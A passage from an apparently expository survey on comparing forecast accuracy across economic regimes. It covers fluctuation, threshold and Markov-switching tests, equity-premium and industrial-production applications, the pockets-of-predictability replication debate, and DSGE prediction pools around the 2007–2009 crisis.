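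When the state variable is an indicator, such as 1 for weak growth and 0 otherwise, T is roughly the sum of two squared t-statistics, one for the mean differential in each regime. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the ranking changed, or even that the gap in accuracy did. With the t-statistics of 3 and 1.5 from the earlier example of expansions and recessions, T is about 11, far above the critical value of 5.99, but the model may be better in both regimes. *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities* (Martins and Perron, 2015) instead tests directly for changes in the mean differential.

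The test may have no power if $h_t$ leaves out the variable that predicts the differential. Including many irrelevant variables also reduces power, because it raises the critical value. Giacomini and White suggest using business-cycle indicators and measures of recent relative accuracy.

The version published in 2006 presents the test as the first step of a rule for choosing a forecast. If the test rejects, the forecaster regresses past differentials on $h_t$ and uses today's values to predict the next differential. The forecaster then chooses the model if the prediction is positive and the benchmark if it is negative, but can require a larger predicted gain before switching. The rule can use only variables that are available when the choice is made, so it can't use official recession dates.

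### Following the differential through time

Sometimes a researcher suspects that the ranking has changed but has no variable in mind to explain it. For this case, Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed the *fluctuation test*, which follows a rolling average of the differential. For a window of m periods centred on t, the statistic is

$$F_t = \frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{window}} d_j$$

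where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the variance of the differential over the whole sample, including its covariances. The researcher computes $F_t$ for every window and takes the largest absolute value. Even when two forecasts are always equally accurate, the largest of many such values will often exceed 1.96, so the test needs a higher critical value, which Giacomini and Rossi obtained by simulation. They also proposed a *one-time reversal test*, which splits the sample at every possible date in turn and is better suited to a single lasting switch.

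Rossi applies the fluctuation test to two forecasts of the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar. One uses the difference between British and American interest rates, and the other assumes no change. Their MSFEs since 1973 are almost the same, at 0.0249 and 0.0245, and tests of average accuracy show no significant difference. The fluctuation test, however, shows that the interest-rate forecast was significantly better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards. For the yearly equity premium, the same test gave no evidence that any of six predictors ever beat the historical mean.

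The window has to be about as long as the phases the researcher hopes to find. A four-quarter recession makes up only a tenth of a ten-year window, so the other 36 quarters can easily mask it. A four-quarter window would isolate the recession, but averages over so few quarters are very noisy.

Rossi explains that a break in the forecasting model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in relative accuracy. In the earlier example, where accuracy changed without a break, one forecaster knew the exact coefficient β of a predictor x. Apart from the rival's error in estimating the average, that forecaster's expected advantage is β² times the variance of x. If β doubles while the variance falls from 4 to 1, the coefficient has changed a lot but the advantage is the same. Similarly, if average returns suddenly rose and two unbiased forecasts missed the rise by the same amount,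 the expected gap between them would not change.

Because the forecaster has to estimate β, a break can produce a tie in another way. If the true coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5 but the estimate is still 1, the model overstates the effect of x by as much as a forecast without x understates it. The two forecasts are then equally accurate, even though x still matters.

### A jump at an unknown threshold

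Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan designed their test for cases where an observed variable determines which forecast is better. In the simplest version, the mean differential jumps when the state variable S reaches a threshold γ:

$$d_{t+1} = \mu + \theta\,\mathbf{1}\{S_t \ge \gamma\} + u_{t+1}$$

The mean is μ below the threshold and μ + θ above it, and the null hypothesis is μ = θ = 0. Like Giacomini and White's test, this test can reject the null because one forecast is always better. Odendahl and colleagues also allow the mean to change gradually around the threshold, or to depend on how far S is from normal in either direction.

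If the researcher knew γ in advance, the test would be routine. Suppose a model is better than its benchmark by an average of 0.3 standard deviations of the differential in 100 months, and worse by the same amount in another 100. The overall average differential is zero, so a test of average accuracy detects no difference. But the mean in each regime has a standard error of about 0.1 standard deviations, which gives t-statistics of about 3 and −3. The sum of their squares is about 18, three times the critical value of 5.99.

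When γ is unknown, the test needs a higher critical value because it searches over many thresholds. If the null is true, there is no threshold, and the selected value is simply the one where chance differences are largest. With twenty independent statistics, the chance that at least one exceeds its 5% critical value is 64%. Statistics at neighbouring thresholds share most of their observations, so they are correlated and the true chance is smaller. How much smaller depends on the data, so no general table of critical values exists.

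Odendahl and colleagues therefore simulate the critical values for each dataset, adapting a method by Bruce Hansen. They multiply each month's contribution to the regression by random numbers with mean zero, which removes any systematic difference in accuracy but preserves the size of the errors and their relation to S. Neighbouring months share some of the random numbers, to allow for correlation between months. They then recompute the statistic at every threshold and repeat this many times. A result is significant at the 5% level if its statistic exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

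Writing W(γ) for the statistic at threshold γ, there are three ways to combine the results:

| Statistic | Definition | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| sup | The largest W(γ) | One sharply defined threshold |
| ave | The average of W(γ) | Moderate evidence across many thresholds |
| exp | ln of the average of exp(W(γ)/2) | High values of W(γ), though less exclusively than sup |

The search usually runs from the 15th to the 85th percentile of S, because a regime with only a few observations would give unreliable estimates. If severe financial stress covers 5% of the months, the test cannot isolate those months, because the smallest regime it allows contains 15% of the sample. At least two thirds of that regime would be ordinary months.

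### Regimes that nobody observes

*A Test for State-Dependent Predictive Ability based on a Markov-Switching Framework* (Fossati, 2018) uses a hidden regime instead of a state variable. The mean and variance of the differential each take one of two values, depending on the regime, and each regime has a fixed probability of continuing into the next period. Fossati estimates the two means by maximum likelihood and tests whether both are zero, comparing the statistic with the ordinary critical value of 5.99.

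Fossati applied a Markov-switching test to forecasts of US output growth from 1987 to 2010, comparing an autoregression with a version of Chauvet and Potter's model that includes a factor and recession probabilities. A test of average accuracy found no significant difference over the 96 quarters, but the Markov-switching test rejected equal accuracy. The two forecasts were practically tied in one regime (mean differential −0.06), while the factor model was far more accurate in the other (mean 24.72, standard error 6.10), which lasted about two quarters at a time. Fossati notes that the rejection comes from four quarters in the recessions of 1990–91 and 2007–2009.

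Four very large values in 96 could indicate a separate regime, but they could also come from a single distribution with fat tails, where extreme values are fairly common. Odendahl and colleagues warn that Markov-switching tests confuse the two. In their simulations, when the data had fat tails but no regimes, a test that assumed normal distributions rejected too often, because a mixture of two normal distributions fits fat tails better than a single normal distribution does. The problem is greater for loss differentials than for most economic series, since squaring the errors exaggerates the extremes.

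Their warning is about tests of whether regimes exist, whereas Fossati tests the regimes' means and uses standard errors that allow for some misspecification. In Fossati's simulations, the test rejected a true null at about the right rate with 74 or more forecasts, but too often with 50. Still, a few large positive differentials, offset by many small negative ones, could look like two regimes with different means even if every quarter's differential came from the same distribution.

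### Which changes each test can detect

To compare the tests, Odendahl and colleagues simulated samples of 50, 100 and 200 forecasts in which one method was better when S was above zero and worse by the same amount when S was below it. The gains and losses cancelled on average. The threshold test rejected equal accuracy more often as the accuracy gap or the sample grew. The average and fluctuation tests rejected it only about 5% of the time however large the gap was, as they would if the two methods were equally accurate.

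The design put the fluctuation test at a disadvantage, though. S was a fresh random draw in every period, so almost every rolling window contained a similar number of favourable and unfavourable periods. In practice, weak growth and tight credit usually last for months. Odendahl and colleagues concede in a footnote that the fluctuation test might do better with a persistent state.

Two further simulations used real state variables, monthly GDP growth in one and an index of financial conditions in the other. The threshold test was again more powerful than its rivals, so its advantage does not depend entirely on the artificial state. However, the test was given the right state variable. It still worked well when the researcher observed that variable with a little noise, but these simulations don't show how it performs when the researcher picks the wrong variable.

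Fossati ran a similar comparison using the actual dates of US recessions and 124 quarterly forecasts. When one model was better in recessions, the Markov-switching test often detected it, but the average and fluctuation tests could not. When one model was better throughout, the average test was the most powerful. In Odendahl and colleagues' simulations of a constant advantage, the threshold test was nearly as powerful as the average test.

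### The term spread when growth is weak

In their main application, Odendahl and colleagues forecast the US equity premium for each of the 552 months from January 1966 to December 2011. They tried seven predictors one at a time: the term spread, the short-term and long-term interest rates, inflation, the variance of share prices, the book-to-market ratio, and the yield gap between riskier and safer corporate bonds. They estimated each model on the latest 240 months and used the average premium over the same months as the benchmark. They also applied the test to forecasts of industrial production when credit is tight.

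The state variable was an estimate of monthly GDP growth. The threshold test rejected equal accuracy only for the term spread, with p-values of 0.020 for the sup and exp statistics and 0.031 for the ave statistic. The average test gave a p-value of 0.57, and the fluctuation test was not significant at the 10% level.

The estimated threshold separates 41% of the months, with weaker growth, from the other 59%. In this table the historical mean's MSFE over all months is set to 1:

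| | Weaker growth | Stronger growth | All months |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSFE of the historical mean | 1.347 | 0.761 | 1.000 |
| MSFE of the term-spread model | 1.283 | 0.792 | 0.992 |
| Relative MSFE | 0.952 | 1.041 | 0.992 |

Both forecasts were much less accurate when growth was weak, but the term-spread model's accuracy fell less. Its MSFE was 4.8% lower than the benchmark's in weak-growth months and 4.1% higher in other months, so it was only 0.8% lower over the full period.

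These gains are much smaller than those for output, where the factor model cut the MSFE for GDP in recessions by about 40% one quarter ahead. But stock returns are so noisy that small improvements can be valuable. Researchers often use John Campbell and Samuel Thompson's rule of thumb that a 0.5% reduction in the MSFE of monthly forecasts is enough to matter to an investor. Odendahl and colleagues add that large gains would be suspicious, because they would imply that investors were ignoring obvious information.

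The "weaker growth" regime covers much more than recessions, let alone crises. Its threshold is 0.78 on a growth measure that averages 0.92, so it includes months in which the economy was growing only slightly more slowly than usual. Of its roughly 225 months, 148 were outside official recessions. The result is therefore weak evidence about crises in particular, and the model may have done much better or worse when a recession was deepest than it did on average over the regime.

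### How strong the evidence is

The ranking reversed in the sample, but the evidence for a reversal is weaker than the evidence for a change in the accuracy gap. When growth was weaker, the model was more accurate, and the mean differential has a t-statistic of 3.8. When growth was stronger, the model was less accurate by only about 1.2 standard errors, so the two forecasts may have been equally accurate. The difference between the regimes has a t-statistic of −3.2. All these figures somewhat overstate the evidence, because they were calculated as if Odendahl and colleagues had fixed the threshold beforehand.

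The simulated p-values allow for the search for a threshold. If the threshold had been fixed beforehand, the two t-statistics would give a combined statistic of about 16 and a p-value well under 0.001. Allowing for the search and for correlation between months raises the p-value to 0.02.

That correction accounts for the search over thresholds but not for the choice of predictor. If all seven predictors were useless and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value of 0.02 or lower would be 13%. The tests use the same returns, so they aren't independent and the true chance would differ, but one such result among seven is not very surprising. The p-values also don't account for some freedom in choosing GDP growth as the state variable.

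The term spread was an obvious candidate because Neely and colleagues had already singled it out. Odendahl and colleagues also cite Emanuel Moench and Tobias Stein, who reached a similar conclusion by a different method in 2021. However, Odendahl and colleagues deliberately used the same forecast period as Neely and colleagues, so their result shows that the earlier pattern holds up under a better test, but doesn't independently confirm it with new data.

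The result also depends somewhat on the length of the estimation window:

| Estimation window | sup | ave | exp | Average test | Fluctuation test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 months | 0.038 | 0.099 | 0.040 | 0.81 | below 0.05 |
| 240 months | 0.020 | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.57 | above 0.10 |
| 300 months | 0.038 | 0.084 | 0.053 | 0.77 | above 0.10 |

The threshold test rejects at the 10% level with all three windows and on every version of the statistic, while the average test is far from rejecting with any window. The fluctuation test also rejects with the shortest window. Odendahl and colleagues attribute that test's failure to reject in their main results to the gains being sporadic, but in at least one version of the exercise the gains were evidently persistent enough to show up in a rolling average. When they added GDP growth as a separate linear control, the ave statistic remained significant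 (p = 0.021) but the sup statistic did not (p = 0.144).

An investor in 1975 or 1990 couldn't have used this regime as it stands. Odendahl and colleagues sort the forecasts by growth in the month when each forecast was made, which is better than sorting by what happened next. But they take the growth figures from a series estimated in January 2021, using data that forecasters didn't have, and they estimate the threshold from the whole period. They say their aim is to explain the past. In 2021, David Harvey and three coauthors used a method they had designed to detect periods of predictable returns as they happen. They found some for other predictors but none for the term spread.

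### Averaging the two forecasts instead of switching

Odendahl and colleagues also ran *encompassing tests*, which ask whether a forecast contains useful information that the benchmark lacks. A forecast can pass such a test without being more accurate than the benchmark, if it points in the right direction but moves too much. The quantity to test is

$$e_1^2 - e_1 e_2$$

where $e_1$ is the benchmark's error and $e_2$ the model's. If its mean is positive, giving the model at least a small weight alongside the benchmark reduces the MSFE.

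For the term spread, the mean was 0.288 in weaker growth and 0.014 in stronger growth, so the spread had useful information in the first regime and practically none in the second. The ordinary average test was enough to detect this information, with a p-value of 0.002. Ignoring regimes hid the model's higher accuracy in weak growth, but not the fact that the term spread was informative.

These averages also show how a simple compromise would have performed. If d is the usual loss differential, a forecast halfway between the historical mean and the term-spread model improves on the historical mean by

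$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(e_1^2 - e_1 e_2) + \tfrac{1}{4}\,d$$

on average. In weaker growth, where d averaged 0.190, this comes to about 0.19, so the halfway forecast would have gained as much as the model itself. In stronger growth, where d averaged −0.093, the loss would have shrunk to about 0.016.

| Strategy | Reduction in MSFE over all months |
|---|---|
| Always use the term-spread model | 0.8% |
| Always average the two forecasts | about 2.3% |
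| Switch at the estimated threshold, with hindsight | about 2.6% |

Averaging the two forecasts would have captured nearly all of the benefit of switching, without requiring growth figures, a threshold or a decision about when to switch. The full term-spread model was probably less accurate than the historical mean when growth was stronger because its forecasts varied too much. A fixed average is therefore a useful benchmark for switching in practice, along with each forecast alone.

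### "Pockets of predictability"

Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023), in *Pockets of Predictability*, argued that daily US stock returns are predictable in short "pockets", separated by long periods when they are not. They identified these pockets from recent relative forecast accuracy, rather than from growth or another state variable. They forecast returns with a regression that gave more weight to recent days, compared these forecasts with the historical mean, and declared a pocket when recent squared errors suggested that the regression would be more accurate.

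This works only if the second step uses past data alone. In *Pockets of Predictability*, a replication in the same journal, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) found that the original code used data from both before and after each date. Future information therefore affected the choice of pockets, and correcting the mistake invalidated most of the original conclusions.

Such a leak can produce what looks like strong evidence of predictability where none exists. Suppose a model and a benchmark have the same expected accuracy every day, and their daily differentials are independent over 20,000 days. If a day counts as a pocket when the average differential over the 500 days around it is positive, about half the days will qualify, and the model's average advantage on them will be about 0.036 standard deviations. With 10,000 pocket days, that is 3.6 standard errors from zero. If the classification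 uses only earlier days, the expected advantage is zero.

In *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba* (2024), Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann acknowledged the error in their original study. They pointed out that the return forecasts had used only past data, so the leak affected whether investors could have found the pockets in time, but not necessarily whether pockets existed. They compared this with recessions, which also become known only after a delay but are still worth studying. The comparison is generous to their method, because official recession dates don't depend on which return forecast did better, whereas the faulty procedure selected days partly because the model had done well on them. They caution against pushing the analogy too far for this reason.

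With the code corrected, their method produced many very short pockets with erratic forecasts, so they shrank the forecasts two thirds of the way towards zero and required each pocket to last at least 21 trading days. These changes restored their main conclusions. For the term spread, they found 20 pockets covering 27% of the sample, seven of them too strong to be easily explained by chance.

Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, then tested how much the repaired method depends on such details. They identified nine choices, such as how far to shrink the forecasts and how to treat extreme ones, and ran all 19,440 combinations. Most produced forecasts that were not significantly more accurate than the historical mean. Single changes could also make a big difference to the profits from trading on the forecasts. For one strategy, the annual return beyond what its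 exposure to the market would explain was 4.51% in the repaired version:

| Version of the strategy | Annual excess return |
|---|---|
| As repaired in 2024 | 4.51% |
| With the time trend from the original method restored | 1.65% |
| With forecasts shrunk towards the historical mean instead of zero | 1.05% |

Farmer and colleagues had described leaving out the time trend as unimportant to their results.

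The share of combinations that fail depends on which alternatives the critics included, and some of these may be choices no careful forecaster would make, so it isn't the probability that the method is wrong. The drop after one change is harder to dismiss, because the original researchers had used the time trend themselves a year earlier. Cakici and colleagues also found that the gains came mostly from before 1990. From 1990 to 2016 the usual test statistics roughly halved and mostly lost significance, and trading costs of 0.1% removed any significant excess return. This fits Timmermann's argument that patterns disappear as investors trade on them, but it would also happen if many of the early pockets had been luck.

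Odendahl and colleagues noted that several of their favourable periods for the term spread, in the early and mid-1970s and the early 1980s, matched pockets of predictability in a 2019 draft by Farmer and colleagues. Since both groups studied the same returns, a run of lucky forecasts in those years would have appeared in both sets of results.

### Sorting by the yield curve instead of by recessions

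Aarab (2019), in *The Aligned Economic Index & the State-Switching Model*, a paper posted online in December 2025, defines the regime by something that investors can see at the time. A month belongs to the "down" state if the yield on ten-year government bonds was no higher than the three-month rate at any point in the previous nine months. Aarab forecasts the monthly equity premium from 1980 to 2017 with three ways of combining sixteen predictors, and sorts the same forecasts both by official recessions and by the yield curve. These are the MSFEs relative to the historical mean:

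| Method | Expansions | Recessions | Up state | Down state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index weighted to track future returns | 0.986 | 0.940 | 0.957 | 1.079 |
| First principal component | 1.014 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Combination of single-predictor forecasts | 0.992 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.992 |

All three methods show the familiar pattern of larger gains in recessions. But when the results are split by the yield curve instead, two of them do better in the up state, and the index, which had its best relative result in recessions, shows a clear loss in the down state. Yield curves usually invert before a recession starts, and Aarab concludes that the index failed around those turning points. An investor who had read that predictors work in recessions, and so used this index whenever the yield curve pointed to one, would have done worse than with the historical mean.

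Aarab then lets the model's coefficients differ between the two states. This lowers the index's relative MSFE from 1.079 to 0.983 in the down state and from 0.974 to 0.959 over all months. The improvement is larger than the term-spread model's average gain in Odendahl and colleagues' study, and the rule uses a signal available in real time. But the yield curve inverted only a few times between 1980 and 2017, so the down-state results depend on few episodes. Aarab also chose the signal knowing that it had preceded several recessions, although varying the nine-month period between three and twelve months did not change the main findings.

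## The 2007–2009 financial crisis: models with financial variables and nonlinear models

The recession of 2007–2009 began in the credit markets, but many of the models central banks had built to forecast output did not include credit. Economists later offered two explanations for the poor forecasts. One was that the models left out borrowing costs and the state of borrowers' finances. The other was that a model with the same coefficients in good and bad times can't describe an economy that behaves differently in a slump. If either explanation is right, models with financial variables or nonlinear models should have become more accurate than their rivals during the crisis.

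### A structural model with and without credit

A *dynamic stochastic general equilibrium* (DSGE) model is a set of equations for how households, firms and the central bank behave. Households decide how much to spend and work, firms set prices and invest, and the central bank changes its interest rate in response to inflation and output. What they all expect in the future affects what they do today. Random shocks, such as a change in productivity, move the economy away from its path, and the equations determine how it returns. Economists estimate the coefficients from past data and then use the equations to forecast.

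In the standard version, firms can borrow freely at the safe interest rate. *Financial frictions* change this. In the best-known form, which Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist set out in 1999, lenders can't check cheaply whether a borrower is really unable to repay, so they charge more to firms that have little of their own money at stake. The extra cost of borrowing is roughly

$$s_t = \zeta\,(q_t + k_t - n_t) + \sigma_t$$

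where $q_t$ is the price of capital, $k_t$ the amount of it, $n_t$ the firms' net worth (all in logarithms) and $\sigma_t$ a shock to how risky firms are. The coefficient ζ is positive, so borrowing costs rise when firms own less of their capital outright.

If a firm has machines worth 100 and debts of 50, a 10% fall in the price of machines cuts its net worth by a fifth, from 50 to 40, because its debt doesn't change. Lenders then charge the firm more interest and it buys fewer machines, which pushes their price down further, a feedback loop that the standard model leaves out.

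Adding financial frictions also lets the model use new data, because one of its variables now corresponds to an observed credit spread, such as the gap between corporate and government bond yields. These yields are available every day, while the first GDP figure for a quarter arrives about a month after the quarter ends. When spreads jumped in the autumn of 2008, a forecaster using a frictions model could enter the new figures straight away, but the standard model had no variable for them. If the frictions model forecasts better, the reason could therefore be its theory or just the spread data.

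### Weighting two models by their past forecasts

Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide (2016), in *Dynamic prediction pools*, compared how accurately a DSGE model with financial frictions and one without them forecast US output growth and inflation from 1992 to 2011. The model with frictions was more accurate in periods of financial distress and less accurate in tranquil ones.

Their method doesn't require anyone to date the periods of distress. Each model produces a *density forecast*, which gives a probability density for every possible outcome, and a *prediction pool* mixes the two:

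$$p_t(y) = \lambda_t\,p^F_t(y) + (1-\lambda_t)\,p^N_t(y)$$

Here $p^F$ is the density from the frictions model, $p^N$ is the density from the model without frictions, and $\lambda_t$ is the weight on the frictions model. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster compares the densities the two models gave it. If the frictions model gave it the higher density, larger values of $\lambda_t$ become more plausible. In a dynamic pool, $\lambda_t$ can also drift over time, so old forecasts gradually lose influence. Del Negro and colleagues explain on the New York Fed's blog that they wanted a method suited to a changing world in which no model is perfect.

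Suppose, as an invented example, that in each of 60 calm quarters the standard model gives the outcome a density 10% higher than the frictions model does. In the crisis quarter that follows, the standard model forecasts growth of 2.5% with a standard deviation of 1.5, the frictions model forecasts −1% with a standard deviation of 2, and growth turns out to be −3%. The frictions model gives that outcome a density about 380 times as high as the standard model does.

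One older method, *Bayesian model averaging*, assumes that one of the two models is right throughout and multiplies together all their past densities. Another keeps a pool but assumes that λ never changes. If the forecaster starts with no preference between the models, the weights on the frictions model are:

| Method | After 60 calm quarters | After the crisis quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model averaging | 0.3% | 55% |
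| Pool with a fixed but unknown weight | 17% | 33% |

Model averaging gave the frictions model almost no weight just before it was needed, then shifted more than half the weight to it after the worst quarter had passed. The pool adjusted less, but it already gave the frictions model a weight of 17%, and so put the probability of growth below −3% at nearly 3%, compared with about 0.01% in the standard model. A dynamic pool would usually adjust faster than the fixed one because it gives the calm quarters less weight as time passes.

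Year-ahead forecasts make it harder to adjust the weights in time. A forecast made in the third quarter of 2008 for growth over the next four quarters can't be scored until after the third quarter of 2009, when the US recession had already ended. To be useful in late 2008, the weights had to respond to forecasts made in 2007 or earlier. Del Negro and colleagues report that they did react in time. The dynamic pool's real-time forecasts were better than those from equal weights, a fixed optimal weight or Bayesian model averaging. The comparison with equal weights is the most informative, because a forecaster could have used them without knowing anything about the models' past accuracy.

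### Models chosen after the crisis

The weights in the pool depend only on past forecasts, but the researchers chose which two models to pool after the crisis. In 2006, a forecaster who wanted to extend a standard DSGE model could have added housing, oil, foreign trade or a more detailed labour market, among other things. By 2014, when a first version of the study appeared, economists knew that credit had been the important omission. A pool that started with equal weights on ten candidate extensions would have given the frictions model an initial weight of a tenth instead of half.

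The objection has limits, because the theory dates from 1999. Nobody invented it to explain 2008, and a forecaster could have built such a model before the crisis. It is fair to credit the mechanism with forecasting value, but much less clear that a central bank using its actual models would have benefited.

The hindsight problem is easier to see when more models are compared. *Macroeconomic forecasting during recessions and expansions* (Čapek, Chalmovianský and Reichel, 2026) used real-time data to compare eleven DSGE models and two *Bayesian vector autoregressions* for the United States and the euro area. Bayesian vector autoregressions pull their coefficients towards simple values so that a large model doesn't fit noise. No model was best overall. Simple models did well in stable periods and at short horizons, while the vector autoregressions forecast interest rates particularly well,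 above all in expansions.

In recessions, richer DSGE models forecast better. This agrees with what Del Negro and colleagues found, but financial frictions were only one of three extensions that helped. The others were a flexible inflation target and a more detailed labour market. Because three different extensions helped, the result is weaker evidence that credit in particular matters than a two-model comparison suggests. With eleven models and few recessions, some extensions will also look good by luck.

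Čapek and colleagues also tested models with shocks designed for the COVID-19 pandemic, but these improved the forecasts only temporarily. Nobody could have specified such a shock in 2019, so the gains show how well economists can repair a model once they know what went wrong. Using real-time data limits a model to the figures available at the time, but economists still designed the model with hindsight.

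### Learning from recent errors or from similar conditions

*Sophisticated and small versus simple and sizeable* (2017) lets the weights change in a different way, using a *forgetting factor* that shrinks the influence of each past forecast as it ages. In the example above, a factor of 0.95 per quarter would make the odds against the frictions model about 6 to 1 after 60 calm quarters, instead of about 300 to 1.

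That study used vector autoregressions, some with constant coefficients and some with coefficients that drift over time. Among the small models, those with drifting coefficients received high weights during the financial crisis, while a constant-coefficient model received most of the weight in other periods. Choosing between models in this way generally improved the forecasts in all three country datasets, especially during the crisis. But the weights were persistent, which kept them from changing sharply after every surprise and also made them slow to adapt to a new regime.

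*Local Prediction Pools* (2021) lets the weights depend on observed economic conditions instead. A forecaster can then change models as soon as conditions resemble those in which another model did well, without waiting for new errors. In quarterly US forecasts of consumer prices, a pool with one optimized set of weights put almost all its weight on the model with the best average record, a vector autoregression with drifting coefficients. The local pools gave more weight to a model built from many small decision trees when it was doing well, and they were more accurate overall. However, this method needs a similar episode in the past, and in 2008 there was no recent US banking crisis of comparable severity to learn from.

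### Industrial production when credit is tight

Odendahl and colleagues used credit conditions to define the regime and tested which predictors improve forecasts of monthly industrial production when credit is tight. They applied the same threshold test as for stock returns to 587 one-month-ahead forecasts up to December 2019. The benchmark was an autoregression, and each rival model added one of eight predictors to it. They re-estimated all models every month on the latest ten years of data.

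Their state variable was the Chicago Fed's adjusted National Financial Conditions Index. It combines 105 measures of financial activity and removes the part that reflects growth and inflation. Zero is average, and higher values mean tighter conditions. The test rejected equal accuracy for three of the eight predictors:

| Added predictor | p-value (sup statistic) | Share of months in the tight regime | Relative MSFE, tight | Relative MSFE, other months | Relative MSFE, all |
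|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job vacancies per unemployed person | 0.021 | 36% | 0.942 | 1.091 | 1.003 |
| New orders for durable goods | 0.004 | 16% | 0.969 | 1.101 | 1.040 |
| Outstanding consumer credit | 0.027 | 29% | 0.996 | 1.049 | 1.020 |

When credit was tight, adding vacancies to the autoregression cut the MSFE by about 6%, and adding new orders cut it by about 3%. In other months both additions raised it by 9% or 10%, so neither model beat the autoregression overall. A forecaster who used the larger model only when credit was tight would have cut the MSFE by about 3.4% with vacancies and 1.4% with new orders, given the thresholds that Odendahl and colleagues estimated from the whole period.

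The gains are also small compared with the general loss of accuracy. In the tight regime for new orders, the autoregression's MSFE was more than four times as high as in other months, and adding the extra predictor removed only a very small part of that increase.

Financial predictors did badly here. The test found nothing significant for the two spreads between Treasury yields and the federal funds rate (the Fed's policy rate), or for the spread between corporate bond yields and that rate, with p-values above 0.5. Adding consumer credit made the forecasts worse in months when credit was looser and left them about the same when it was tight. So when credit was tight, orders and vacancies became useful for predicting production a month ahead, but the credit variables remained unhelpful. These findings don't directly contradict the DSGE results, because financial strain may take longer than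 a month to affect factories, and the corporate spread also moves with the slope of the yield curve, which makes it an imprecise measure of credit risk.

Testing eight predictors raises the chance of a false positive. The result for new orders remains significant after a Bonferroni correction (8 × 0.004 = 0.032), but the result for vacancies does not. The evidence is stronger that the gap in accuracy changes between regimes than that it reverses. In the fitted threshold regressions, the difference between regimes has a t-statistic of 2.9 for vacancies and 2.5 for new orders, while the losses in looser months are less than one standard error from zero.

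However, those regressions are not very consistent with the MSFEs. For vacancies, they imply that the larger model was more accurate on average across all months, though its MSFE was slightly higher. For consumer credit, they imply that the autoregression was more accurate in both regimes, though the MSFE ratio in tight months is just below one. The framework allows the regressions to include past differentials, which might explain the mismatch, but the size of the gains remains rather uncertain.

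The position of the threshold matters too. For new orders, the estimated threshold was 0.767, well above the natural dividing line of zero. A separate test of equal accuracy gave a statistic of 0.26 for months above zero and 2.17 for months above 0.767. Odendahl and colleagues take this as a reason to estimate the threshold rather than assume it. That is reasonable, but the 2.17 overstates the evidence for a difference in accuracy, because the search selected 0.767 precisely because accuracy differed so much there.

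Autoregressions and leading indicators were standard tools long before 2007, so hindsight in choosing models is less of a problem here than in the DSGE comparisons. But the data do reflect hindsight. The production series come from a recent database and include later revisions, and the Chicago Fed introduced its index only after the crisis. A forecaster in 2008 could have watched credit spreads, but not this index or its estimated thresholds.

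### Nonlinear models with no outside information

All the forecasting equations for industrial production were linear, with the same coefficients whatever the state of the economy. In *Macroeconomic forecasting during the Great Recession*, Ferrara, Marcellino and Mogliani (2012) tested whether nonlinear equations would have forecast more accurately. They compared five kinds of nonlinear equation with a linear autoregression on 383 quarterly series from 19 countries, including output, prices, interest rates and exchange rates.

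In a *threshold autoregression*, the coefficients change when an earlier value of the series, or of its growth, crosses a cut-off c:

$$y_{t+h} = \begin{cases} \alpha_1 + \beta_1 x_t + \varepsilon_{t+h} & \text{if } z_{t-d} \le c \\ \alpha_2 + \beta_2 x_t + \varepsilon_{t+h} & \text{if } z_{t-d} > c \end{cases}$$

Here $x_t$ contains recent values of the series and $z_{t-d}$ is the value that triggers the change. Two of the other models make the same change gradually. Another switches according to a hidden regime, and the last lets the coefficients drift a little each quarter. They all use only past values of the series being forecast.

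Ferrara and colleagues compared forecasts for the three years before the crisis with forecasts for 2007–2009:

| Measure | 2004–2006 | 2007–2009 |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead: median relative RMSFE | 1.007 | 1.011 |
| One quarter ahead: nonlinear model more accurate | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| One quarter ahead: significant wins per 100 significant losses | 84 | 64 |
| Four quarters ahead: median relative RMSFE | 1.013 | 1.007 |
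| Four quarters ahead: nonlinear model more accurate | 42.7% | 41.7% |
| Four quarters ahead: significant wins per 100 significant losses | 94 | 63 |

If slumps were when nonlinear models came into their own, their share of wins should have risen in the crisis. It fell slightly, and the balance of significant results moved clearly towards the linear model. With only twelve quarters in each period, the tests for any one series are weak, so the pattern over hundreds of series is more informative than any single rejection. (The series aren't independent, since one global recession hit most of them at once.)

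The table slightly overstates how well the nonlinear models did, because Ferrara and colleagues dropped the worst 5% of the error ratios to keep absurd forecasts from dominating the results. Counting the dropped cases as defeats would lower the nonlinear models' share of wins at the one-quarter horizon during the crisis from 42.5% to about 40%.

Nonlinear models did systematically better, however, for interest rates and prices, and for Japan. The version with drifting coefficients was the best of the five, and in 2004–2006 it beat the linear model one quarter ahead for about 60% of the series. Vector autoregressions with drifting coefficients also received high weights during the crisis in *Sophisticated and small versus simple and sizeable*, but here the drifting-coefficient model had its best results before the crisis, and it also had some very bad ones.

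Rare events make a threshold model hard to estimate. The longest estimation window had 135 quarters, and the search for a cut-off could leave as few as a tenth of them in one regime, so up to seven coefficients might be estimated from about 13 quarters. A linear model uses the whole window to estimate its coefficients.

The published version, by Marcellino, Ferrara and Mogliani (2015), offers another reason. The results are more consistent with unusually large shocks than with an economy that became more nonlinear. If the shocks to a linear economy become four times as large, all forecasts' errors grow, but the linear forecast is still the right one because the economy's coefficients haven't changed.

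Under this explanation, financial data could still have improved forecasts. As the example of a common component at the start showed, larger shocks can make a noisy indicator more useful even if the coefficients don't change. Univariate models use no indicators, so their failure suggests that nonlinear equations alone would not have helped, but it isn't evidence against using credit spreads.

Hindsight is less of a worry in this comparison than in the others, because all five types of model were in use by the early 1990s and Ferrara and colleagues fixed the number of lags and other choices with data up to the end of 2003. They used revised data rather than the figures forecasters had in 2008, so the study doesn't fully recreate the forecaster's position, but it comes closer than the others in its choice of models. Ferrara and colleagues found no sign that the ranking changed in favour of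 the more sophisticated models.

### Machine learning in periods of stress

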